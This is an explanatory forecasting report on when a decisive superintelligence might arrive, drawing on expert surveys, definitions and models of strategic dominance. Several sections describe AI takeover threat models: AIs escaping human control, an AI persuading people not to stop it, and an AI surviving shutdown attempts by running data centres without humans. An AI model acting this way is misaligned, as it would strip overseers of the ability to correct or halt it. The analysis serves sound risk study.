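# The Probability of Decisive Superintelligence by 2050 and Its Place in Long-Range Forecasts

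## What is being forecast, and where does AI stand now?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence much better than the best humans, or than large human organisations, at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. People have tried to forecast its arrival since the 1960s, and some forecasters now ask about a decisive superintelligence, meaning one whose arrival settles, in a way that is hard to reverse, who or what directs the long-run future. Some forecasters put the chance of a decisive superintelligence by the end of 2050 at roughly one in three, while others go much higher and some go lower. Any forecast for the year 2200 or 3000 that assumes human institutions will still make the major decisions depends on this probability.

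### AGI and superintelligence

Most forecasts place artificial general intelligence (AGI) before superintelligence. A fairly demanding definition of AGI is AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as skilled humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, stays close to OpenAI's founding charter and defines AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also describes a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others to give each system a percentage score, using tests from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the serious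 gaps.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. This rules out programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman at the board game Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins but at little else. For comparison, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is fixed at 2010 because otherwise the human team could in principle win by building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

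AGI and ASI are best thought of as regions on a scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among the report's co-authors, proposed in 2007 to define an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Nobody can calculate that score exactly, but it gives "more intelligent" a meaning even above the human level. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at that level, because engineers can copy a digital system together with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware and pool the experience of many copies, none of which is possible with brains. They also say a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, because physics and the theory of computation limit any system. They do not take it for granted that an ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate.

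### Whether, when, and what it settles

People arguing about AI often merge three separate questions: whether AI will reach a given capability, when it will do so, and whether that will settle the future. Someone can be sure that superintelligence is possible but have no idea when it will arrive. It is also consistent to expect it in 2035 and think that governments, rival laboratories and ordinary institutions will keep enough power that nothing is settled for good.

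Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between stages of adoption. A capability may first exist inside a single company, then enter widely used products, and only later measurably affect jobs, productivity or national security. The gaps between these stages can be long or short. After American factories began to adopt electric power, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment before 2045 could therefore both be right. The same gap appears in a 2023 survey, in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

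A system might become decisive before that sequence is complete, by gaining control over the future from inside the company that built it, before the public had ever used it. AI might also remake the whole economy without settling who is in charge.

### From Good to 2050

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, an early dated forecast in this field that failed.

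Genewein and colleagues credit the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with first discussing, in 1985, the possibility that self-improving AI would grow hyperbolically. In hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and the curve reaches what mathematicians call a singularity. No physical process does that, because shortages slow the growth and bend the curve into an S long before. The dispute is over how capable AI would become before its growth slowed.

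The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined how fast the transition to superintelligence might happen, whether the makers of a superintelligence could control it, and whether the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a lead in technology and other forms of power large enough to achieve complete world domination. The book is the main source of the idea that a superintelligence could settle the future as well as change it.

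No single work seems to have made 2050 the customary date. It is a round number, and for about a decade it was near the middle of the best-known forecasts. A survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013 found a median estimate of between 2040 and 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra compared the growth of computing power with estimates of how much the human brain uses, and arrived at a median of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues record that many central estimates for AGI have since moved to the 2030s. This makes 2050 a rather late date for AGI, but forecasters still disagree widely about whether a superintelligence that determines the future will arrive by then.

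### Reading a probability and a range of dates

The probability of decisive superintelligence by 2050 is a degree of belief, because the event is a one-off. It can't be checked against hundreds of similar cases, the way a 30 percent chance of rain can. Betting gives a degree of belief a precise meaning. Someone who puts the chance at one in three should regard £33 as about a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens, which is odds of two to one against. Real bets of this sort work badly, since the money is tied up for decades and might be of little use to the winner. A fair die gives the same meaning without a bet, because a forecaster who says one in three is as confident of the event as of rolling a one or a two.

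The outcome alone therefore cannot show that the forecaster was wrong, because a die often lands on one or two. A critic can instead examine the reasoning behind the number and the forecaster's record on other questions.

A forecast of a date is a set of such probabilities, one for each period. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event an even chance of having happened. The lower quartile is the date by which the chance reaches 25 percent, and the upper quartile the date by which it reaches 75 percent. Suppose that a forecaster spreads 100 chances for decisive superintelligence like this (the numbers are invented):

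| Period | Chances out of 100 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2035 | 15 | 15 |
| 2036–2050 | 18 | 33 |
| 2051–2070 | 17 | 50 |
| 2071–2100 | 15 | 65 |
| After 2100 | 15 | 80 |
| Never | 20 | 100 |

The forecaster puts the chance of decisive superintelligence by the end of 2050 at 33%, with a median date of 2070. Both figures describe the same belief, so the median does not imply that nothing will happen by 2050. The lower quartile is about 2044, and the upper quartile is sometime after 2100. If the forecaster had put more than a 25% chance on "never", there would be no upper quartile.

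The median also does not determine the probability of arrival by 2050. Another forecaster might share the median of 2070 but place nearly all the chances between 2060 and 2080, leaving almost none by 2050. The median depends on what the question assumes, so the same forecaster can truthfully report different dates without a change of mind. Some surveys tell people to assume that the event will happen, or that it will happen this century. If the forecaster in the table assumes that decisive superintelligence will come at some time, only 80 chances remain and the median moves from 2070 to about 2059. If the forecaster assumes that it will come by 2100, 65 chances remain and the median is 2050.

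In January 2026, Cotra published a real forecast in this form about the "time horizon" of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps. METR, the evaluation organisation where she now works, grades software tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this figure is not how long an agent can run on its own. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any eight-hour piece of office work, because the test tasks are unusually self-contained and easy to score.

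The best agent in January had a horizon of about five hours. For the end of 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, the estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast felt much too conservative. Since May, METR has marked measurements above 16 hours on those tasks as unreliable, so we cannot tell from them where in her range the year is ending.

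### AI at the end of 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, though at OpenAI people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AI has also proved mathematical conjectures that no one had been able to prove. In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counted this as only the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to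 be solved. In August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported that the proof sits within 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

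These abilities are very uneven. According to OpenAI's own figures for November, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. The same month, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the time horizons implied by benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80 percent reliability,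 the benchmark-based figures were 33 and 41 times too long. By the definitions above, such systems fall short of AGI in the demanding sense, and well short of superintelligence.

They may nonetheless be bringing it closer. METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that the company's AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*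 (2026).

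## What would make a superintelligence decisive?

If AI research keeps accelerating, it may eventually produce a system that outperforms large organisations of human experts. Governments, companies and voters might still remain in charge. Writers disagree about how much more it would take to determine the future, partly because some define the threshold by what an AI can do and others by the power that somebody gains from it.

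### The competing thresholds

Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence is the easiest to check, because it concerns performance alone. An observer could give the same problems to an AI and to teams of experts and compare the results. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, which an AI passes only if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with help from a large group of humans, but they kept the easier test. An AI could pass either test on a laboratory's computers without controlling anything outside them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Anyone who uses this definition will expect the arrival of superintelligence to be close to decisive,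 because the definition already includes military superiority.

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, instead uses the speed of technological change as its measure. It describes an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if given control of laboratories and factories. An observer could look for new machines, medicines and materials arriving at about a hundred times the usual rate. Their absence would be only weak evidence against such an AI, because its owners might never give it that control.

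Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is a matter of relative power, and its holder need not use it, so it is hard to observe even in hindsight. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and people still disagree about whether it could have dominated the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter about this advantage, one reader argued that the United States could have won control by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

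A holder who used the advantage fully could create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly, so a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. An observer could check for a singleton by looking for any government, company or AI that could defy the highest authority and get away with it. This might be difficult, because a machine that enforced only a few background rules could be almost undetectable to the people living under it.

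Alexander's point of no return is the moment after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to kill everyone immediately, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. Alexander adds that the AI must be able to survive the attempt, so it needs a plan for producing power and running data centres without humans. An observer could check whether people can still shut the AI down and whether the data centres would keep running without human workers, but nobody could safely run the full test. Humanity could also pass this point unharmed if the AI happened not to want to harm anyone.

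These definitions combine four separate conditions: breadth of ability, real-world power, a lead over rivals, and irreversibility.

| Threshold | Breadth of ability | Real-world power | Lead over rivals | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's superintelligence | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| A century of technology in a year | Required across technology | Only the potential, given laboratories and factories | Not required | Not required |
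| Decisive strategic advantage | Not required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Singleton | Not required | Required | No rival remains at the top | Likely, since it can suppress threats |
| Point of no return | Not required | Required | Over humanity as a whole | Required |

Three of the thresholds do not require broad ability. Alexander thinks the point of no return may be easiest to pass with an AI that is superhuman at persuasion, because it could talk people out of stopping it even if it was not yet superintelligent in other respects.

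### Applying the conditions

A laboratory model could be superhuman at mathematics and code and at nothing else. The systems behind the 2026 proofs are already some way towards this. Such a model would lack the breadth of a superintelligence, and proving theorems would not give anyone control of an army or an economy. But much of AI research consists of writing and testing code, so the model might help its owners build a broader successor, which might be decisive. In that case, a forecaster should date the arrival of decisive superintelligence by the successor.

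Suppose a dozen companies and governments own superintelligences of roughly equal strength. None has a decisive strategic advantage, so whether the future is settled depends on who controls the AIs. If human institutions control them and can still change course, the future remains open. Alexander thinks this arrangement could last, because AI companies, their investors and the suppliers of chips and electricity might all prefer to keep the existing economic and political system and share the gains from trade rather than risk those gains by fighting over control. If the AIs no longer obey people, humans may have lost control permanently, even while the AIs compete with one another. A singleton could also form without a leader if all the AIs came to hold the same values.

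AI could also take over economic and political decisions so slowly that no single moment of takeover occurs, a process usually called gradual disempowerment. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, includes this route in its collection of expert statements on how people might lose control of superintelligence. Organisations delegate more decisions as AI systems get better at them. The pressure to delegate is strongest in competitive fields such as war, where commanders fear falling behind rivals who hesitate less. Eventually the systems are so embedded in infrastructure that people are unwilling or unable to shut them down. The process meets the condition of irreversibility once people can no longer take back the powers they have delegated, though observers might disagree by decades about when that happened.

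In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores a related danger, that human-level AGI could radically concentrate the global economy and break democratic institutions without any malicious superintelligence. He treats this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with severe consequences.

The hardest case to classify is one state with a one-year lead. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists several things that could follow the first AGI. One is "not much", because competitors soon catch up and effects on the wider world are slow to appear. In that case the lead would matter about as much as a one-year lead in most industries. It would matter far more if a great deal of progress took place within the year.

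### How a lead in time could become a lead in power

Some experts expect the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate the rest, a view that Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. In their argument, the leader's AI first takes over most AI research. If that sets off the intelligence explosion Good described, the leader pulls further ahead of rivals whose progress still depends on human researchers. The leader then uses its AI to develop military technology, such as missile defences, large swarms of coordinated drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and automated factories that mass-produce weapons. Once the leader can disarm its rivals with little effort or risk, it can force them, by threat or attack, to stop their own AI programmes, leaving nobody to catch up.

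Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by outgrowing the rest of the world. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. The essay illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time in years and k sets the strength of the feedback.

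In an invented example, two economies have starting sizes of 120 and 100, and k is 0.0005. They begin by growing at 6 and 5 percent a year. After ten years their sizes are 300 and 200, so the leader's advantage has risen from 20 to 50 percent. After sixteen years they are 3,000 and 500. Because this is hyperbolic growth, the equation can describe only a limited period. It also leaves out trade and the spread of technology between countries.

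*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, presents a fuller model of two competing economies. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and amount of hardware. Across thousands of combinations of assumptions, Sytsma found two broad patterns. In one, imitation and the slow adjustment of capital erode the lead. In the other, the feedback passes a critical strength and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that people keep control of it, so the results show that both patterns are possible, but not how likely either is.

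### A six-month gap at two speeds

The size of a leader's advantage depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader and both are progressing at today's pace. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) by about 1.5 a year, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. Together these make a factor of 11.25 a year, or about 3.4 in six months. The leader therefore has about 3.4 times the follower's effective compute, and the follower will reach the leader's current level in six months.

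Now suppose the leader's AI reaches the stage at which it makes algorithms improve ten times faster, while hardware and spending grow as before. The follower will need another six months to reach that stage. By then the leader will have made five years' worth of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Hardware and spending contribute a further factor of about 1.9, which brings the gap in effective compute to a factor of roughly 470. If the follower then accelerates just as much and neither side slows down, the follower will remain six months behind, which amounts to five years of algorithmic progress at the 2026 pace.

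On the same assumptions, a state with a one-year lead would be ten years ahead. If all technology advanced at Alexander's rate of a century per year, a six-month lead would put a state fifty years ahead.

These figures do not measure power directly. Genewein and colleagues point out that each further gain in ability may require exponentially more effective compute, so a factor of 470 might yield only a few such gains. A tenfold acceleration is also an assumption, and it might last only briefly.

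### What could stop a leader

Most technological leads have eroded because followers can copy what leaders had to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. Forethought gives recent examples from AI. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a published graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to build, and anyone who can buy access to a model can train another on its outputs. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, which would spread new technology to other countries. A German manufacturer, for example, might follow a superintelligence's instructions to build robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It would also need to start with more than half of world output, because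 otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the United States and its allies together produce more than half.

In a LessWrong forum discussion under *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that ordinary spying, leaking and copying happen at human speed, so a country deep in an intelligence explosion might invent things faster than others could copy them. The commenter thought a head start of years would definitely be enough and months might be, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded the country. This argument works well against slow imitation, in which a rival studies a product and works out how to make it. It is weaker against the theft of a finished model, because a thief who copies the model's files gets all the progress in them at once. In the worked example,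 a follower who stole the leader's model every month would never be more than about ten months behind in algorithms. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and the commenter expected hacking a more advanced rival to become much harder.

A company would also have to deal with its own government. In Katja Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. He thought the main exception was a jump in ability so fast and unexpected that nobody had prepared.

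Nuclear deterrence is a more serious obstacle to conquest, because a country that can destroy its enemy's cities does not need to match its enemy's AI. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that superintelligence could provide missile defences or cyberattacks that prevent launches. No country can rely on such a defence today, and a leader who wrongly trusted one could lose millions of people. Deterrence is also dangerous because, as Alexander points out, countries that expect to lose the race might be tempted to strike the likely winner while they still can. Nuclear weapons protect less against being outgrown, since a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's growth rate would be hard to believe.

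Greater intelligence cannot entirely remove the limits set by physical production. George Hotz, a programmer whose company, comma, makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, makes this argument in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). He writes that chips take about three months to make, that parts take three weeks to ship from China by sea, and that suppliers send the wrong parts or parts that fail after twenty minutes. He thinks human speed is usually not the cause of these delays. In the worked example, the leader would have time for only about two successive rounds of chip production before the follower reached the same stage. The lead in software could still be large, because better algorithms can run on existing chips. Turning that lead into missile defences or an army of robots would take longer, giving rivals time to copy, steal or attack. Production times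 are therefore a strong reason to doubt that a six-month lead would be decisive, but a much weaker reason to doubt a lead of several years.

Governments could also agree to share control. Alexander favours an arrangement in which the United States and China monitor each other's data centres and limit training to an agreed rate. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a RAND strategy published this year recommends that the United States build technology to verify such agreements. The participants would have a reason to resist being dominated by a smaller group, because if 51 of 100 equal economies can join together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this worry, so the worry does not guarantee restraint. Shared control would prevent one country from getting ahead,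 but it could still settle the future, since a permanent agreement that nobody could leave or overturn would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

A lead of a few months looks insufficient by itself. To dominate, the leader would need a large and sustained acceleration, good protection against copying and theft, enough time to build physical things, and some way around nuclear retaliation. A lead of several years during rapid progress would be much harder to dismiss.

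### Is the intelligence explosion the right thing to watch?

The economist Noah Smith is increasingly sceptical that discussions of AI safety should focus on a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) writes that almost every such discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself rapidly and whether to slow it down to prevent this. He also summarises the evidence on both sides.

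Sytsma's results partly support this view. In the model, an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for lasting economic dominance. A leader can also become dominant because wide use of its AI produces data that improve the AI, or because its profits pay for data centres that rivals cannot match. Gradual disempowerment does not require an explosion either, so someone who watched only for an explosion could miss both outcomes.

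The best reply comes from another sceptic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who sees no sign that an explosion is close. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, while humans keep the essential work in between that is hard to formalise. He welcomes this bottleneck because it leaves enough points at which people can check what the AI is doing. Research in which AI improves AI without human involvement could remove those points, so he thinks it is a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence itself. Sytsma's simulations also suggest that the cause of a lead affects whether anyone can undo it. A follower who acts early can delay or prevent dominance when the lead comes from accumulated data and capital, but a lead from an intelligence explosion generally resists intervention once it is under way.

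In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about the direction of AI with claims about speed and scale. Smith's doubt is reasonable as far as direction is concerned, because AI could end up in control after either a slow or a fast transition. Speed still affects whether this happens by 2050 and how long people have to correct a mistake, so a forecast should include both routes.

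### The working definition

In this report, a superintelligence counts as decisive only if it has broad ability and it or the people who control it have enough real-world power to settle the long-run future in a way that is hard to reverse. A lead over rivals is one way to gain that power, but it is not required. A superintelligence becomes decisive when everyone else can no longer plausibly change the outcome, even if nobody notices at the time.

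Decisive superintelligence includes gradual disempowerment by superintelligent AI, with or without a single leader. It also includes rival superintelligences that have collectively escaped human control, a permanent agreement between governments to share control of superintelligence, and an AI that has passed the point of no return but treats people well. An unused strategic advantage counts if its holder could keep it indefinitely. The American atomic monopoly shows that this is not always possible.

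Rival superintelligences do not count as decisive while human institutions direct them and can still change course. Carvalho's case, in which AI breaks democratic institutions, also does not count if that AI never rises above human level. A forecaster who includes that case should give a somewhat higher probability.

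## What do expert panels and forecasters say about 2050, and how accurate have they been?

No large survey seems to have asked about decisive superintelligence as defined above. Researchers have instead asked when machines will be able to do people's work, when a panel or a particular philosopher will agree that AGI exists, and how much AI will change society. Published probabilities of AGI by 2050 range from about 20 percent to more than 60 percent, partly because the questions and dates differ.

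### Surveys of AI researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in late 2012 and early 2013. The recipients had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on AGI, belonged to the Greek association for AI, or were among the 100 most cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom asked them for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, if science continued without major disruption. The 170 people who replied gave median years of 2022, 2040 and 2075, and the most cited authors among them gave medians of 2024, 2050 and 2070.

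Müller and Bostrom then asked how soon superintelligence would follow, meaning machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10 percent chance within two years of the earlier milestone and a 75 percent chance within thirty. The median for thirty years was 90 percent among people from the AGI conferences and 50 percent among the most cited authors. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from the AGI conferences and only 29 from the most cited authors, so the overall figure gives more weight to people who already took a special interest in AGI.

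The question closest to decisiveness was about the long-run effect on humanity. On average, respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18 percent, and the most cited authors put it at 8 percent. Such a catastrophe would settle humanity's future, but so might some of the outcomes that respondents counted as extremely good. The questionnaire did not distinguish those outcomes from good futures that people still direct.

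The research group AI Impacts has run larger surveys. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When about 700 researchers answered a nearly identical question in 2022, the combined date for a 50 percent chance was 2060. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

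These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asked others for the chance within a set number of years. The second kind of question generally produces later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can move estimates by ten to fifteen years.

The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" made a much bigger difference. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the forecast was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including the time employers need to adopt the machines, but AI Impacts had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation too. Most of the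 69-year gap therefore looks like an effect of wording. The 2022 survey used the same wording for occupations and got 2164, so the forecast became 48 years earlier in one year.

Even a complete set of answers does not determine a single date. Each researcher supplies three points, and analysts must fit a smooth curve to them, then combine the curves of many researchers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examines the judgements that both steps require. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 10, 20 and 90 percent. Their median is 20 percent and their mean is 40 percent, and an analyst could defend either as the group's opinion.

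### Superforecasters and other forecasting groups

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. Eighty of them joined 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win prizes for good written arguments. Hadshar reports the AI forecasts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

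Superforecasters and AI experts estimated how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm, by a given year, that AGI exists. The median superforecaster said 1 percent for 2030, 20.5 percent for 2050 and about 75 percent for 2100. The median AI expert said 9, 46 and 87 percent. Only five AI experts and about thirty superforecasters answered.

In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. That is lower than the superforecasters' tournament figure for 2050, although the people and definitions differed and the later survey offered no reward for accuracy. Superforecasters in the later survey also gave a 3.8 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, but only a 3 percent chance before 2100. The experts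 gave 16 and 10 percent. An event cannot be less likely by a later date, so these medians do not come from a single worked-out view of the century.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong competitive record, gave 63 percent for AGI by 2050 in January 2023. The group defined AGI as a system that could pass for a top-5-percent human with access to experts, while a judge tried to expose it. Hadshar lists this figure beside the tournament's. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which were less than three months apart. The difference also reflects who was forecasting, since the superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts on most of the tournament's questions and disagreed with them most about AI.

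Crowd forecasts now favour much earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. Nearly 2,000 people had contributed, using a four-part definition of AGI. The median was once fifty years away, but it has not moved steadily. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracked well-known forecasters and found that most moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026. Everyone in its sample who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 then moved it earlier again.

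### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best current evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in the summer of 2025. Each month it asks new questions of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public, and it repeats some questions to track changes in opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

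The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent probability of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

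Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of agreed AGI by the end of 2050 at about 40 percent, which is half of 80. Converting that into a probability of decisive superintelligence requires several more assumptions. The superforecasters in this panel differ from those in the 2022 tournament, and the definition has changed, so a comparison with the earlier 20.5 percent is loose. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do.

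The panel also predicted AI's importance in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is a change on the scale of an epoch, such as the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24 percent chance and level 10 an 11 percent chance, for a total of 35 percent. Superforecasters gave them 23 and 8.5 percent, for a total of 31.5 percent.

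Those totals are close to one in three, but they don't measure the probability of decisive superintelligence by 2050. Agriculture transformed human life without giving anyone permanent control over the future, and AI could do the same. A decisive system might also exist in 2040 before its effects on society became large, and the panel's question covers only the years to 2040. Level 10 is the better comparison, because humans did come to determine what happens to most other large animals. But panellists could also choose level 10 for an AI that transforms everything under human direction.

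Among people who answered both the first and eighth waves, the expected level on this scale rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's expected level rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Two later waves did not report a new date for AGI, but they show what panellists think would follow from fast progress. In the ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts considered a scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that scenario, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. With slow progress, the figure was 1 percent. These forecasts do not measure the chance of decisive superintelligence, because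 a disaster of that size might not determine humanity's long-term future, and a superintelligence could do so without killing anyone.

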